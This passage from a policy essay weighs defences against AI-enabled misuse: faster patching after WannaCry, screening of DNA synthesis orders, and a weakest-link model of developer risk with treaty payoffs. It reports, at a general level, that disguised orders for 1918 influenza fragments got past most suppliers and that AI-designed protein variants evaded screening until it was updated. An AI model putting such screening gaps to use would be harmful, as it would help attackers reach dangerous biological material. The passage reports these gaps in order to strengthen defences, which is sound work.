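The WannaCry attack shows what can happen to the organisations slowest to install security patches. Microsoft published a patch in March 2017, and 59 days later the attack spread through unpatched computers. It was developed without an AI model, and it disrupted at least a third of the hospital trusts in England's National Health Service.

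Besides giving defenders early access to the strongest closed models, members could agree to publish test results for any new open model within days. They could also decide in advance which repairs come first and who warns whom, perhaps through the US-China incident channel, when an institute finds a dangerous ability in newly published weights. But more warning time helps only if organisations install the patches, and many that run old hospital equipment or power stations can't easily do so.

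### Screening orders for DNA

Biological misuse allows another kind of defence, because a model's advice can't make anyone ill by itself. Someone who wanted to build a dangerous virus from scratch would need its genetic material, and most laboratories order DNA from specialised companies. These companies can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. These checks don't depend on which model the customer consulted or whether anyone tested it.

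Screening has its own weakest link, since an attacker can order from the company that checks least. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, promise to screen and say that they account for about 80 per cent of the market. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's knowledge, placed disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 suppliers, and 36 sent the fragments. Some of those companies presumably screened their orders and missed the disguise, so the gap isn't due only to companies that don't take part.

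AI makes screening harder, but companies can improve their screening. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers and their colleagues reported in *Science* that they had used open AI tools to design more than 70,000 versions of 72 proteins of concern, such as toxins. Companies' screening programs missed many of these versions. After an update, the programs caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to still work. The researchers tested the designs only on computers, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful. Developers can correct a faulty screening program, unlike published weights, but every supplier then has to install the correction.

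Governments have been slow to require any of this. Under a 2024 American framework, laboratories with federal funding were to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. His AI Action Plan that July again called for federally funded institutions to use such suppliers. Early in 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to require the suppliers themselves to screen. Britain has issued voluntary guidance, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act.

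A rule on DNA orders should be easier to agree on than a rule on AI testing. It costs suppliers little and doesn't slow anybody in a race, so the $k$ of the race model is close to zero. It also requires no access to anyone's models. But it covers only one danger. It can't stop a hacker, and it does little against poisons that people can make from ordinary chemicals.

### When the laxest developer matters less

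Defences of this kind reduce the power of the laxest developer to decide everyone's safety. An attacker would need both a model that helps and a target or supplier with its guard down. Take the earlier example of four developers with a 1 per cent risk of causing a catastrophe and a fifth with 20 per cent, and suppose that defences stop a share $s$ of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. The chance of at least one catastrophe becomes

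$$P = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1-(1-s)\,p_i\bigr).$$

| Share of attacks that defences stop | Chance of catastrophe | Reduction if the laxest developer halves its risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2% | 9.6 points |
| Half | 11.8% | 4.9 points |
| Nine tenths | 2.4% | 1.0 point |

The laxest developer still accounts for most of the remaining risk, so this is still a weakest-link problem, but the stakes are lower. The table is based on the assumption that defences work equally well against every developer's models. An ability that defenders had never seen could get past those defences much more often, so the first release at each level still matters most.

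The four countries would also have less to gain from a treaty. If good defences halved the value of testing to each of them, their $b$ would be 1, 2, 2 and 5. Without a treaty they would test at 1, and the best standard would be 2.5. Reaching it would gain them 4.5 in total, a quarter of the earlier 18, and Country 1 would need a payment of 1.125 instead of 4.5. Governments that can't agree on testing can therefore recover part of the loss by investing in defences, and each can start without waiting for the others.

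Preparation causes a problem when only the rich countries do it. If Country 4 alone halved its $b$ to 5, the best standard would fall to 3.75. Country 4's gain from reaching the best standard, before paying Country 1, would fall from 19.5 to 3.7. Country 4, which had the most reason to pay for everyone's testing, would lose most of that reason, while Countries 2 and 3 would be as exposed as before. To avoid this, members could share patches, early access and screening programs as part of the testing agreement.
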